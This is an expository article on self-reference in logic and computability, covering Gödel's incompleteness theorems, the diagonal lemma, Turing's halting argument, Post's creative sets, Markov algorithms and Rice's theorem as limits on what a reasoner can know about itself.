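# The limits of self-reference for idealised reasoners: what machines, provers and stronger reasoners can know about themselves

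## What it means for a reasoner to model itself

An idealised reasoner is a machine or formal theory that has unlimited time and memory and makes no mistakes. Logicians have studied such reasoners since the 1930s, when Kurt Gödel, Alfred Tarski and Alan Turing each found something that even an idealised reasoner cannot do. In each case, the limit arises when the reasoner reasons about itself. Later logicians have worked out in some detail which parts of its own reasoning such a reasoner can describe, predict, express or certify.

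At this level of idealisation, two reasoners that end up accepting the same statements count as the same reasoner, whatever they are made of and however long they take. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), for instance, defines an agent as the set of statements it knows, written in a fixed formal language.

### Programs and theories

A theory is a set of sentences closed under logical deduction, meaning that it contains every sentence that follows from its members. These members are called theorems. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms cover addition, multiplication and induction on the natural numbers. Checking a proof in PA is mechanical because PA is a formal system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* requires that, in a formal system, an algorithm can decide whether a statement is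 an axiom and whether a step applies a rule correctly.

A program can therefore go through all possible derivations in order of length and print the last line of each correct one. Every theorem eventually appears on the list, and no non-theorem ever does. But a sentence's absence at any given moment doesn't show that it is a non-theorem, because the program may print it later. Logicians call a set that some program can list this way computably enumerable.

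Getting from a program that prints a theory's theorems to a set of axioms for that theory is less obvious. William Craig found a way to do this in 1953. *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories* (Salehi and Seraji, 2015) uses a version that replaces each printed sentence with a padded one. If the program prints the sentence A at step 12, the axiom is "A and 12 = 12". The padding changes nothing logically, but it makes the axioms checkable, because one can read off the number, run the program for that many steps, and see whether A comes out. So a theory has a checkable set of axioms exactly when some program lists its theorems. There are only countably many programs but uncountably many theories, so some theories have no such program. These include theories of great interest, above all true arithmetic, the set of all arithmetical sentences true of the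 natural numbers.

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, sound if it proves only truths, and complete if, for every sentence of its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. Every sound theory is consistent, because a contradiction cannot be true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. Completeness alone is easy to achieve. The set of all sentences is a complete theory, but it is useless because it contains every contradiction. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* mentions a more useful example, Presburger arithmetic, which is roughly PA without multiplication. It can be both sound and complete because its language is too limited to describe its own proofs.

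### Four kinds of self-model

To say that a reasoner "models itself" can mean at least four things, and they differ a lot in difficulty.

A reasoner might have a complete description of itself, and nothing about being a machine prevents this. For example, a one-line Python program can print its own source text by filling a template with a quotation of that same template. In *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, Higuchi (2025) uses Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem to derive the general result that any standard numbering of programs includes a program that outputs its own number on every input.

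Prediction also requires working out from the blueprint what the reasoner will do. Turing's halting problem is the classic obstacle, and *Can Humans Escape Gödel?* (McCullough, 1995) uses a simple example to show why predicting oneself goes wrong. An experimenter gives a subject two buttons, "yes" and "no", and asks, "Will you push the 'no' button?" Pushing either button gives a wrong answer. A truthful subject must therefore push neither, which makes "no" the right answer. Onlookers can say so, but the subject cannot give that answer with the buttons, despite being no less intelligent than they are, and thinking harder will not help.

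A theory can express which sentences are its theorems if its language contains a theoremhood predicate, a formula P(x) that is true of exactly the code numbers of those theorems (the coding is explained below). PA has such a predicate but cannot settle every question stated in terms of it. For many sentences that PA does not prove, it also cannot prove that they are unprovable in PA.

Finally, a reasoner might certify itself by proving that it is consistent or sound. Once P is available, the reasoner can express its consistency in a single sentence: P does not hold of the code of "0 = 1". Soundness is harder to state because it involves truth as well as proof. For theories like PA, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the well-known obstacle to such proofs.

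A reasoner can have some of these abilities without the others. In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2013) constructed a machine that knows exactly which program it is. The trade-off is that it does not know that what it knows is true.

### Sentences as numbers

PA is about numbers, so before it can have theorems about its own theorems, somebody has to turn sentences into numbers. Gödel's method gives each symbol a small code and then uses the codes as exponents of successive primes. In the numbering of *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, the symbol 0 has code 1 and the equals sign has code 5. The string "0 = 0" becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1, and its code number is

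2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2 × 243 × 5 = 2430.

Since every number has only one factorisation into primes, anyone can recover the string from 2430. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, so applying the same method again gives each proof a code number too.

This coding turns facts about symbols into facts about arithmetic. The variables have the codes 2¹², 2¹⁴, 2¹⁶ and so on, so "n codes a variable" means "n = 2^(12 + 2y) for some y". The relation "n codes a proof in PA of the sentence coded by m" is far more complicated, but a program can check it, and every relation that a program can check can be expressed by a formula in the language of arithmetic. Putting "there is an n such that" in front of that formula gives PA's theoremhood predicate.

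The words "there is" in that last step matter because checking a given proof is routine, but finding out whether a proof exists may require an endless search. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks definitions by how many of these unbounded searches they nest, measured by how often "there is" and "for all" alternate at the front of the formula. Bounded quantifiers, such as "for all y below x", do not count, because a finite check settles them.

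| Level | Form of the definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-0 | bounded quantifiers only | x is prime |
| Sigma-1 | there is a y such that … | x codes a theorem of PA |
| Pi-1 | for all y, … | x codes a sentence that PA does not prove |
| Sigma-2 | there is a y such that for all z, … | program x halts on only finitely many inputs |
| Pi-2 | for all y there is a z such that … | program x halts on every input |
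| Delta-n | one definition of each kind, Sigma-n and Pi-n | for n = 1: x codes a correct proof in PA |

The pattern continues upward without end, and each level includes the ones below it. The Delta-1 sets are those that a program can decide, and the Sigma-1 sets are the computably enumerable ones. A reasoner that some program can imitate therefore has a Sigma-1 theoremhood predicate, while stronger reasoners have predicates higher in the hierarchy or outside it.

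### The diagonal lemma

A sentence of arithmetic cannot refer to itself by containing the numeral for its own code, because that numeral is always longer than the sentence. For example, "0 = 0" has three symbols, but its code is 2430, which the language of arithmetic writes as a 0 with 2430 successor signs in front of it. A sentence can therefore refer to itself only by describing its code.

An English sentence can also refer to itself without containing the words "this sentence". An example is "'Yields an unprovable sentence when applied to its own quotation' yields an unprovable sentence when applied to its own quotation." This means that applying the quoted predicate to its own quotation produces an unprovable sentence. The sentence produced that way is the example itself, so the example means that it is itself unprovable.

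The diagonal lemma is the arithmetical version. For any formula A(x) there is a sentence G such that the theory proves

G if and only if A(the code of G).

The proof needs only substitution. Let sub(i, j) be the code of the sentence you get by putting the numeral for j in place of the variable in the formula with code i. Substitution is a mechanical operation on strings, so arithmetic can define sub, and PA proves its correct value in every particular case. Let B(x) be the formula A(sub(x, x)), let n be the code of B, and let G be the sentence B(n).

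Written out, G is A(sub(n, n)), where sub(n, n) is the code of the result of putting n into the formula with code n. The formula with code n is B, so the result is B(n), which is G. Hence sub(n, n) is the code of G, and G is equivalent to A(the code of G).

Strictly, the language has no symbol "sub", so B is the longer formula "there is a y that equals sub(x, x) and satisfies A". The two sides are different strings, as Higuchi points out, and the lemma establishes only that the theory proves them equivalent. The lemma holds for every formula A, including those unrelated to proof.

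### Four conditions that no theory can meet together

With A chosen as "is not a theorem", the lemma yields the result that organises the whole subject. McCullough proved it in a review of Roger Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind*, a book that argues from Gödel's theorem to the conclusion that human reasoning goes beyond anything computable. No theory T can meet all of these conditions:

- (a) T contains enough arithmetic to code its own syntax, including the operation sub.
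- (b) T has a theoremhood predicate P(x) in its own language.
- (c) T is sound.
- (d) T is complete.

To prove this, suppose (a), (b) and (c) hold. By (a) and (b), the formula "not P(sub(x, x))" belongs to the language of T. Let n be its code, and let G be the sentence "not P(sub(n, n))". As before, sub(n, n) is the code of G, so G is true if and only if G is not a theorem of T.

If T proved G, then G would be false and T would have proved a falsehood, which contradicts (c). So T does not prove G. G is therefore true and its negation is false, so by (c) T does not prove the negation either. T leaves G undecided, so (d) fails.

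The argument does not assume that T is computable. McCullough complains that even experts tend to think incompleteness affects only computable theories, and he plausibly attributes this to the fact that the one well-known theory no program can list, true arithmetic, is complete. True arithmetic is complete because it lacks (b), since by Tarski's theorem no arithmetical formula defines arithmetical truth. McCullough's counterexample, which he calls ZFC+, adds every true sentence of arithmetic to the usual axioms of set theory. No program can list its theorems, but the language of set theory can define arithmetical truth, so ZFC+ has a theoremhood predicate, and if it is sound it is incomplete. This is awkward for Penrose, because if a mathematical theory of the brain ever defines which statements an idealised human would find beyond doubt, the same G appears for humans, whether or not the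 brain computes.

The proof does not even use closure under deduction. It applies to any set of accepted sentences, however haphazardly the reasoner came by them.

Salehi and Seraji show precisely what a definable theory gains by going beyond computation. If a sound theory contains a small amount of arithmetic and its axioms have a Sigma-n definition, then there is a true Pi-n sentence it cannot prove. For n = 1 this is Gödel's result. A larger n can move the unprovable truths higher in the hierarchy, but does not eliminate them.

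For computably enumerable theories, J. Barkley Rosser's refinement of Gödel's argument allows (c) to be weakened from soundness to consistency, but this doesn't work in general. Salehi and Seraji construct a counterexample by starting from a weak arithmetic and going through all sentences in order, adding each one if it is consistent with what is already there and adding its negation if it is not. The resulting theory is consistent, complete and definable in arithmetic. By the four-way theorem it must prove falsehoods, but the construction doesn't show which ones. Salehi and Seraji also find errors in two published proofs that tried to extend Rosser's version to theories that no program can list.

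McCullough also says that under a few "mild conditions" on P, a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency. One of the usual conditions is that whenever T proves a sentence, T also proves that the sentence is a theorem. A computably enumerable theory with enough arithmetic meets this condition because it can verify the finite computation that produced the sentence, but a theory that no program can enumerate may not. *Godel's Second Incompleteness Theorem for Definable Theories* (2016) describes a definable extension of PA that is sound for sentences up to a certain level of the hierarchy and proves that it is. So the four-way theorem settles what a reasoner can express and decide, but not whether it can certify itself.

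Every reasoner, however strong, lacks at least one of (a) to (d), and much of the difference between kinds of reasoner lies in which ones they lack.

### Lawvere's theorem

*Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (Lawvere, 2006), a reprint with commentary of a 1969 paper, traces the arguments of Cantor, Russell, Gödel and Tarski to a single fixed-point theorem. In its simplest form, the theorem concerns a square table whose rows and columns carry the same labels, with an entry E(a, x) in row a and column x. If every function from labels to entries occurs as some row, then every function g from entries to entries has a fixed point. The proof applies g to each entry on the diagonal. This gives the function g(E(x, x)), which must be some row a, and at column a that row gives E(a, a) = g(E(a, a)). Diagonal arguments use the contrapositive. If g swaps "yes" and "no", it has no fixed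 point, so some function from labels to entries is not a row. For the four-way theorem, the labels are the codes of formulas, and E(a, x) is "yes" when putting x into formula a gives a theorem. If T were sound and complete, each row would have "yes" exactly where its formula is true, so the row for "not P(sub(x, x))" would be the diagonal with "yes" and "no" swapped, which cannot be a row. Higuchi warns against reading too much into the unity of these arguments, since in logic most of the work goes into coding and substitution, which the abstract theorem assumes. *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument* (Roberts, 2021) proves the theorem from weaker axioms and finds diagonal arguments that Lawvere's original formulation does not cover.

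## Machines that try to predict machines

The diagonal lemma depends on an operation that puts a formula's own code into that formula. Programs can do the same with program text without first encoding it as numbers, because the text is already a string that another program can read, copy or run.

### How a program gets hold of its own text

Here is a two-line version of the self-printing Python program from the previous section:

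```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template in which `%r` marks where Python will insert a quoted string, `\n` stands for a line break, and `%%` becomes a single percent sign. The second line fills the template with a quotation of the template itself. The template spells out everything in the program except the quoted string, which is the template, so the result is the whole program. *The Recursion Theorem* (Minea, 2019) describes self-printing programs in general as containing a stored description of part of themselves, plus code that prints the description and the remainder.

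Kleene's recursion theorem extends this from printing a program's own text to using it in any computation. For any program T that takes a program text and an ordinary input w, there is a program R that, on input w, does exactly what T does when given R's own text and w. A programmer may therefore write "obtain my own text" as a line in any program. This holds for Java, Python and Lisp as well as for Turing machines, according to lecture notes from the University of South Carolina.

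The proof follows the diagonal lemma almost line by line. Let fix(p, q) be the text of program p with its first input fixed as the string q and its second left open, which is routine to produce from p and q. Let B be the program that, on inputs x and w, computes fix(x, x) and then runs T on that text and w. Let R be fix(B, B). Running R on w means running B on B's text and w, which in turn means running T on fix(B, B) and w. Since fix(B, B) is R, running R on w is the same as running T on R's own text and w.

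A machine can have a complete description of itself without needing an endless series of descriptions inside descriptions. The computer scientist John Case shows how with a picture in the University of Delaware's *Machine Self-Reference*. A robot with a transparent front faces a mirror and a board. It sees its entire mechanism in the mirror and copies its program onto the board, correcting for the mirror's reversal of left and right. The copy is outside the robot, so the robot doesn't have to contain a picture of itself containing a picture of itself. The robot can then use the copy in any computation. Programs get their copy without a mirror, in a way Case compares to the reproduction of single-celled organisms. Lawrence University's *A machine that prints its own description* adds that such a machine cannot see itself and only behaves as if it could.

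Case also reports that his student Jim Royer showed in his doctoral work that neither self-reference nor if-then-else can be built from the other alone, but that the two together are enough to build every control structure. The combination also causes the problems in the rest of this subject, because a program with access to its own text and an if-then-else can look up a forecast about itself and act on it.

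### Turing's machine reaches its own number

Turing (1936), in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, showed that a single universal machine can read the description of any other machine from its tape and print whatever that machine would print. We can therefore predict a machine by running its description and watching, except when the question is whether something will never happen.

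Turing designed his machines to run for ever, printing an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, such as the binary digits of a real number. He called a machine circle-free if it prints infinitely many of these digits, and circular if it prints only finitely many. Every machine has a description number, much as every formula has a code. Turing asked whether some machine D could read any machine's description number and correctly determine whether that machine is circular or circle-free.

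Turing assumed that D exists and combined it with the universal machine to make a machine H, which goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. At each number N, H uses D to test whether N describes a circle-free machine. If it doesn't, H moves on. If it does, H adds one to a counter r, computes the first r figures of that machine's sequence, and prints the r-th. H prints the first figure of the first circle-free machine's sequence, the second figure of the second machine's sequence, and so on down the diagonal.

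H must itself be circle-free, because D always gives an answer in finite time, a circle-free machine always gets to its r-th figure, and there are infinitely many circle-free machines for H to work through. But H also has a description number, K, which it eventually reaches.

At K, the verdict "circular" would be false, since H is circle-free, so D has to give the verdict "circle-free". H then has to compute the first r figures of its own sequence and print the r-th. It can compute the first r − 1 because they come from numbers below K. To find the r-th, H follows its own instructions until it reaches K, where they again require it to compute the first r figures of H and print the r-th. H therefore never finds the r-th figure, which makes it circular. The verdict "circle-free" is then false too, so D cannot exist.

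Turing knew a shorter proof, in which the machine prints the opposite of each diagonal figure and so contradicts itself. He avoided it because it might leave readers with a feeling that "there must be something wrong". The longer proof is also more informative, because H copies the diagonal faithfully and isn't designed to contradict any verdict. It fails because the rule for its next figure refers to that same figure. Case's robot could finish copying its program because the copy was only text, but if H runs its own copy, that run soon includes another run of the same copy, and so on without end.

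Turing used this result to show that no machine can decide even the simpler question of whether a given machine M ever prints a 0. Suppose a machine E could. Let M₁ be M altered to print some other mark in place of its first 0, let M₂ replace the first two 0s, and so on. A machine G could then use E to test M, M₁, M₂ and the rest in turn, printing a 0 whenever one of them never prints a 0. If M prints only finitely many 0s, some altered version prints none, so G prints a 0. If M prints infinitely many, G never prints a 0. Applying E to G therefore determines whether M prints infinitely many 0s. The same method works for 1s, and the two answers together determine whether M is circle-free. No machine can decide that, so E cannot exist.

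### The contrarian program

Textbooks now usually ask whether a program halts, and they use the short proof that Turing avoided. Let D be any program that takes a program text and an input, and outputs either "halts" or "runs for ever". By the recursion theorem there is a contrarian program C that does the following on any input w:

1. Obtain C's own text.
2. Run D on that text and w.
3. If D outputs "halts", loop for ever. If D outputs "runs for ever", stop.

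Whatever D outputs about C is false. The University of South Carolina notes use the same construction with "accept" and "reject" in place of halting. They start from an arbitrary D rather than assuming a perfect predictor, so for each program proposed as a predictor, the argument produces a specific case that the program gets wrong.

A crude predictor runs the given program for a million steps, then outputs "halts" if the program has stopped and "runs for ever" otherwise. Its contrarian C begins by running this predictor on C. The predictor starts simulating C, the simulated C starts a simulated predictor, and the nesting continues until the outermost predictor reaches its limit. It then outputs "runs for ever", and C does the opposite and stops. The forecast is wrong, but only because C needs slightly more than a million steps to finish. A predictor with a limit of two million steps would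 be right about this C, but wrong about its own contrarian.

For any one program and input, the correct answer is either "halts" or "runs for ever", so a trivial program that always prints that answer predicts the case perfectly. But no single method works for every case. Adding an oracle for the halting problem lets a machine predict all ordinary programs, but not all programs that use the oracle, because a contrarian can also use the oracle to work out what the machine predicts and do the opposite.

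Suppose the predictor D is never wrong but may run for ever without giving a verdict. Then it gives no verdict on its contrarian C, since either verdict would be wrong. C therefore waits for D for ever, so the statement "C runs for ever" is true. As in the experiment with the two buttons, an onlooker who trusts D can give the correct answer, but D cannot. This argument is very close to Gödel's theorem, with "outputs" in place of "proves".

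### Post's anticipation and his creative sets

The American logician Emil Post had reached much of this fifteen years before Turing. According to *Generating, solving and the mathematics of Homo Sapiens* (De Mol, 2013), Post spent 1920–21 at Princeton looking for a single algorithm that would decide all of mathematics. He treated proof as the rewriting of strings, ignoring what the formulas mean.

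Post changed his mind because even tiny systems were hard to predict. In one of them, each step removes the first three symbols of a word, then adds 00 to the end if the word began with 0, or 1101 if it began with 1. The word 110111010000 comes back after four steps. But Post could find no general way to tell what would happen to other starting words, and De Mol wrote in 2013 that the problem was still open for this system. Post then turned to a similar kind of rewriting system, which he called normal form, and showed that it could reproduce the whole of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's formalisation of mathematics. He concluded that no method could decide what systems in normal form will generate.

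This conclusion depended on the assumption that normal systems can generate anything that any process can generate. Post believed this because he had worked with such systems for months, and he realised that readers without that experience would have little reason to believe it. *Closing the Circle* (2014) notes that he did not submit the work to a journal until 1941, when he called it an "anticipation" of the results of Gödel, Church and Turing. De Mol recounts that Hermann Weyl rejected the manuscript for the *American Journal of Mathematics*, which published only a much shorter version. After Post's death, Martin Davis printed the full text in his 1965 collection *The Undecidable*, according to the bibliography at MacTutor.

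Post (1944) observed in *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems* that if one program lists the members of a set and another lists the non-members, you can decide whether any number is in the set by running both at once until the number appears in one of the lists. So if a set is computably enumerable but undecidable, no program can list its non-members.

We get such a set, U, by numbering all the programs that list numbers and including n whenever program n lists n. A program can list U by running all of these programs in parallel and listing n when program n does. If program m lists only non-members of U, then m can't be on its own list, because that would put m in U. Since m is not on its own list, it is not in U, so the list omits at least one non-member, m itself.

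We can add m to the list, but a different program produces the longer list, and that program misses its own number too. Post called a computably enumerable set creative if a computable method can take any program that lists only non-members and find a non-member it missed. His main example was a set K that codes all true statements of the form "program B lists n". Every computably enumerable set reduces to K, so a method for deciding K would decide them all. The provable formulas of many formal theories also form creative sets, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Creative set*. For these theories, any program that lists only unprovable formulas misses one that we can compute from the program.

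Post concluded that mathematical thinking "is, and must remain, essentially creative". The theorem supports this less directly than the name suggests, because finding the missed number is itself a mechanical step, as the definition requires, so no individual extension needs any creativity. Post's point was about the process as a whole. One can keep extending the list beyond any finite number of steps, and any program that takes over the extending will itself miss something. The new number is guaranteed to be a non-member only if the original list contained no mistakes. Post acknowledged that there is no general method for checking this, so anyone who extends a list in this way first needs grounds for trusting it.

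Post also constructed undecidable sets that he called simple. A simple set is computably enumerable and has infinitely many non-members, but any program that lists only non-members lists only finitely many of them. A sound formal theory can therefore prove only finitely many of the true statements of the form "n is not in S" when S is simple.

### Markov's algorithms and a problem without machines

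The Soviet mathematician Andrei Markov wanted a definition of algorithm that worked directly on words, meaning strings of symbols. In *The Theory of Algorithms*, Markov (1958) remarked that a vague notion was enough while mathematicians only claimed to have algorithms, but that proving no algorithm exists for a problem requires an exact definition. He found the existing definitions roundabout. Recursive functions, for example, apply to formulas only after someone has coded the formulas as numbers.

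His normal algorithms, which he developed in 1947, are ordered lists of replacement rules. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Normal algorithm* entry describes how they run. At each step, the algorithm takes the first rule whose left side occurs in the word and replaces the leftmost occurrence with the right side. It stops when no rule fits, or after using a rule marked as final. An algorithm is applicable to a word if this process eventually stops. For instance, the single rule "ba → ab" sorts the letters of any word made of a's and b's, turning "bab" into "abb".

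An algorithm's rules are themselves text, so we can ask whether the algorithm is applicable to its own text. If we ignore how the arrow is coded, the rule "ba → ab" is applicable to its own text, because one step changes that text to "ab → ab", which contains no "ba", and the algorithm stops. The rule "a → aa" is not applicable to its own text, because the text contains an "a" and each step adds another, so the algorithm never stops.

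No normal algorithm can decide in every case whether a normal algorithm stops when given its own text. If one could, we could alter it so that it ran for ever on the texts of self-applicable algorithms, which do stop, and stopped on the texts of all others. Given its own text, the altered algorithm would stop if and only if it did not stop. Markov also proved that there is a universal normal algorithm, which can run any other from its text (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Universal normal algorithm*). We can use it to confirm every case in which an algorithm stops on its own text, but no algorithm can confirm every case in which one does not, as with Turing's machines and Post's sets.

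All these undecidable questions are about programs, but some questions that don't mention programs are undecidable too. In the late 1940s, Markov and Post independently proved this for a problem that the Norwegian mathematician Axel Thue had posed in 1914. It concerns an alphabet and a finite list of equations between words. You may replace either side of an equation with the other wherever it occurs, and the problem is to decide whether you can turn one given word into another this way. Algebraists call this the word problem for semigroups.

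The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Algorithmic problem* entry gives an undecidable example with five letters and seven equations, due to G. S. Tseitin:

ac = ca, ad = da, bc = cb, bd = db, eca = ce, edb = de, cca = ccae.

Some questions about this system are easy. For example, "eac" equals "ce", because ac = ca turns "eac" into "eca", and eca = ce turns that into "ce". If two words are equal, a search through all possible replacements will eventually find the connection. If they are not, the search may run forever, and no algorithm can tell in every case whether it will.

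Equations like these seven can imitate a machine. A word records the contents of the machine's tape, its current state and its position, and each instruction becomes an equation between small pieces of such words. With suitable equations for cleaning up at the end, the starting word equals a fixed final word exactly when the machine halts. The imitation still works when equations are used backwards, because the machine has only one possible next step from any configuration, so a backward step followed by a forward one returns to where it started. Kalmár (1952), in *Another proof of the Markov-Post theorem*, reached the same result by instead using an undecidable question of Kleene's about whether certain computable functions ever take the value 0.

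Similar results followed in other fields. Pyotr Novikov proved that the word problem for groups is undecidable in general, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers. This second problem was the tenth on David Hilbert's list, and Post had written in 1944 that it "begs for an unsolvability proof".

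### Rice's theorem

A program has other properties of interest besides whether it halts. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) covers every property of the set of numbers that a program lists. If some computably enumerable sets have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide from a program's text whether the program's set has that property.

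The recursion theorem gives a short proof. Suppose D decides the property, and let A be a program whose set has it and B a program whose set doesn't. By the theorem, there is a program that obtains its own text, runs D on it, and then imitates B if D outputs "yes" and A if D outputs "no". D is wrong about this program either way.

Rice's theorem is about what a program lists, so it does not apply to many questions about the program's text and running time. An algorithm can check whether a program has fewer than a hundred characters, or whether it prints anything within its first thousand steps. But an idealised reasoner is identified with the set of statements it accepts, and the theorem covers every fact about a computable reasoner that depends only on this set. These include whether it ever accepts "0 = 1", whether it accepts infinitely many statements, and whether it accepts exactly the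 theorems of PA.

A program can list all the inconsistent reasoners, meaning those that accept "0 = 1", by running every reasoner in parallel and listing each one that accepts it. But no program can list all the consistent reasoners and nothing else. Rice also proved that if a property holds of some finite set but fails for a larger computably enumerable set that includes it, no program can list exactly the programs with that property. Consistency is such a property, because it holds of the set containing only "0 = 0" and fails once we add "0 = 1".

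Rice also showed that no program can list exactly the programs that produce a given set. A machine with a complete copy of its own text therefore has no general way to recognise other texts that describe the same reasoner. Rice proved the same undecidability result for programs that halt on every input, and even for primitive recursive programs, which never carry out an unbounded search.

### Forecasts with a time limit

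Some undecidable questions become decidable when a time limit is added. For every program p and number t, one can decide whether p outputs "yes" within t steps by running p for t steps. The interesting question is whether one can find out sooner.

In general, there is no way to predict whether a program will output "yes" within t steps much faster than by running it. Suppose a program D answers every such question correctly. Consider a contrarian program that, given t, obtains its own text, runs D on the question of whether it will itself output "yes" within t steps, and outputs the opposite of D's answer. The contrarian takes only slightly longer than D, so if D finishes early enough for the contrarian to answer within t steps, D's answer is wrong. D must therefore take nearly t steps or more, which is about as long as running the program. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns built a general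 theory on arguments like this in 1965. Their time hierarchy theorem is, roughly, that machines with sufficiently more time can solve problems that machines with less time cannot.

The limit on a machine forecasting its own answer can be shown without a contrarian. If a machine contains a routine that always produces the right forecast well before the machine finishes, that routine is a faster program for the same problem. So a machine can reliably forecast its own answer early only if it is slower than it needs to be. When no substantially faster program exists, as with the question about t steps, no such routine exists either. But Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for some computable functions, every program can be replaced by another program that is much faster on all but finitely many inputs, so a different program can always forecast the answer sooner on those inputs.

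Machines can still make many narrower predictions about themselves. If a program's main loop counts down from a thousand and nothing inside the loop can run forever, the program is certain to stop, and another routine in the same program can establish this by inspecting the code. A program that cuts off its search after a million steps and then outputs "no" can also predict roughly when it will answer, but not which answer it will give.

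Limited memory also makes a machine easier to predict, at least for an observer with more memory. A machine with ten bits of memory, including the record of where it is in its program, has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible configurations. If it has no outside input and is still running after 1,024 steps, it has repeated a configuration and will loop for ever. A larger machine can count the steps and always determine correctly whether the ten-bit machine will halt. The ten-bit machine can't do this for itself, because the counter alone would fill its memory.

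A machine can also forecast its own answer by fixing it in advance. For example, a program can print "yes" as its forecast, run a computation that is sure to end, and then print "yes" as its answer. The forecast is always right, but only because the computation cannot change the answer.

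## Theorem provers as strong as arithmetic

A theorem prover is a program whose outputs are theorems, so its forecasts about its own output are claims about what it can prove. PA can express such claims with its theoremhood predicate P(x). Below, T is PA or any extension of PA whose theorems a program can list.

We write □A for "P holds of the code of A", or informally "T proves A". We also write ⊥ for "0 = 1", ¬ for "not", → for "if … then" and ↔ for "if and only if". The sentence ¬□⊥ then expresses the consistency of T. Whether T proves A is a fact about T, but □A is itself a sentence of arithmetic, which T may or may not prove.

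### Gödel's first theorem

The four-way theorem already implies that T is incomplete if it is sound. Gödel's own version from 1931 makes no use of truth, which will allow T to carry out part of the argument itself. The diagonal lemma, applied to "is not a theorem of T", gives a sentence G for which T proves

G ↔ ¬□G.

Suppose T proves G. Then some number n codes the proof, and T can prove by calculation that n codes a proof of G, so T proves □G. But T also proves ¬□G, because that follows from G. So if T is consistent, it doesn't prove G, and G is true.

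Now suppose T proves ¬G. Then T proves □G, the claim that some number codes a proof of G. If T is consistent, no number does, and T proves this separately for 0, 1, 2 and so on. Gödel called a theory omega-inconsistent if, like T here, it proves that some number has a property and also proves, for each particular number, that it lacks that property.

An omega-inconsistent theory proves that some number has a certain property, but also refutes this for each particular number. Such a theory need not contain a contradiction, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of the refutations. In his 1987 puzzle book *Forever Undecided*, the logician Raymond Smullyan compares this to a cheque marked "payable at some bank" in a universe with infinitely many banks. If every bank refuses it, the cheque is bad, but the holder can never show this, because there are always more banks to try.

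Gödel therefore showed that T neither proves nor refutes G if T is omega-consistent, a stronger assumption than consistency. The theorem needs very little arithmetic. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, used the proof assistant Lean 4 to check the theorem for extensions of the theory R₀, assuming only that the extension proves no false Sigma-1 sentence. The axioms of R₀ give individual sums and products such as 2 + 3 = 5, state that different numerals are unequal, and list the numbers below each numeral. They don't include induction or any general law of addition.

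### Rosser's improvement

In 1936, Rosser found a different sentence, R, that T can neither prove nor refute as long as T is consistent. T proves that R is equivalent to the statement that for every proof of R, there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller code number.

Suppose T proves R, and let n be the code of the proof. If T is consistent, it has no proof of ¬R, so no number below n codes one. T can check these finitely many numbers, so it proves that R has a proof without a smaller-numbered proof of ¬R, which amounts to ¬R. T then proves both R and ¬R, which contradicts its consistency.

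Suppose instead that T proves ¬R, and let m be the code of that proof. If T is consistent, none of the numbers from 0 to m codes a proof of R, and T can prove this too. So T proves that any proof of R would have a code larger than m, and hence that a proof of ¬R with a smaller code, namely m, would exist. But that is equivalent to R, so T proves both R and ¬R and is again inconsistent.

The difficulty in the second half of Gödel's argument was that T had to rule out infinitely many possible proofs of G. Rosser's comparison of code numbers leaves only finitely many to rule out.

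### The derivability conditions and the second theorem

Gödel noticed that the first half of his own proof uses only elementary reasoning about numbers, so T should be able to carry it out. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays worked out in 1939 what this requires, and Martin Löb later reduced their requirements to three derivability conditions:

- **D1.** If T proves A, then T proves □A. Whenever T proves something, it also proves that it does.
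- **D2.** T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). T proves that its theorems are closed under the rule that takes A and A → B to B.
- **D3.** T proves □A → □□A. T proves D1 about itself.

D1 holds by the argument already given for G. D2 holds because putting a proof of A after a proof of A → B and adding the line B gives a proof of B, and T can describe this operation. D3 takes much more work, because it requires formalising the whole argument for D1 inside T. According to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, this takes about a dozen pages. Checking it by computer adds another layer, and Saitou and Noguchi describe the result as a formal system inside a formal system inside a formal system. They avoided writing out most of the formal derivations by showing that the required sentences hold in every structure that satisfies the axioms.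 Gödel's completeness theorem, a different result from 1930, then guarantees that the derivations exist.

The conditions don't define provability. The predicate "x codes a sentence" also satisfies all three. What they provide is enough to derive the second theorem. Each of the following lines is a theorem of T:

1. G → ¬□G (diagonal lemma)
2. □G → □¬□G (from 1, by D1 and D2)
3. □G → □□G (D3)
4. □G → □⊥ (from 2 and 3, since □G and ¬□G together yield a contradiction)
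5. ¬□⊥ → ¬□G (from 4)
6. ¬□⊥ → G (from 5, by the diagonal lemma)

Line 5 is the first half of Gödel's first theorem, stated and proved inside T: if T is consistent, it doesn't prove G. By line 6, if T proved its own consistency, ¬□⊥, it would prove G. A consistent T doesn't prove G, so it doesn't prove its own consistency either. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Some weaker provers don't meet the conditions, and a few of those prove their own consistency.

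T also proves the converse of line 6. From a contradiction T could prove anything, including G, so T proves □⊥ → □G, and therefore G → ¬□⊥. T thus proves that Gödel's apparently artificial sentence is equivalent to the consistency of T.

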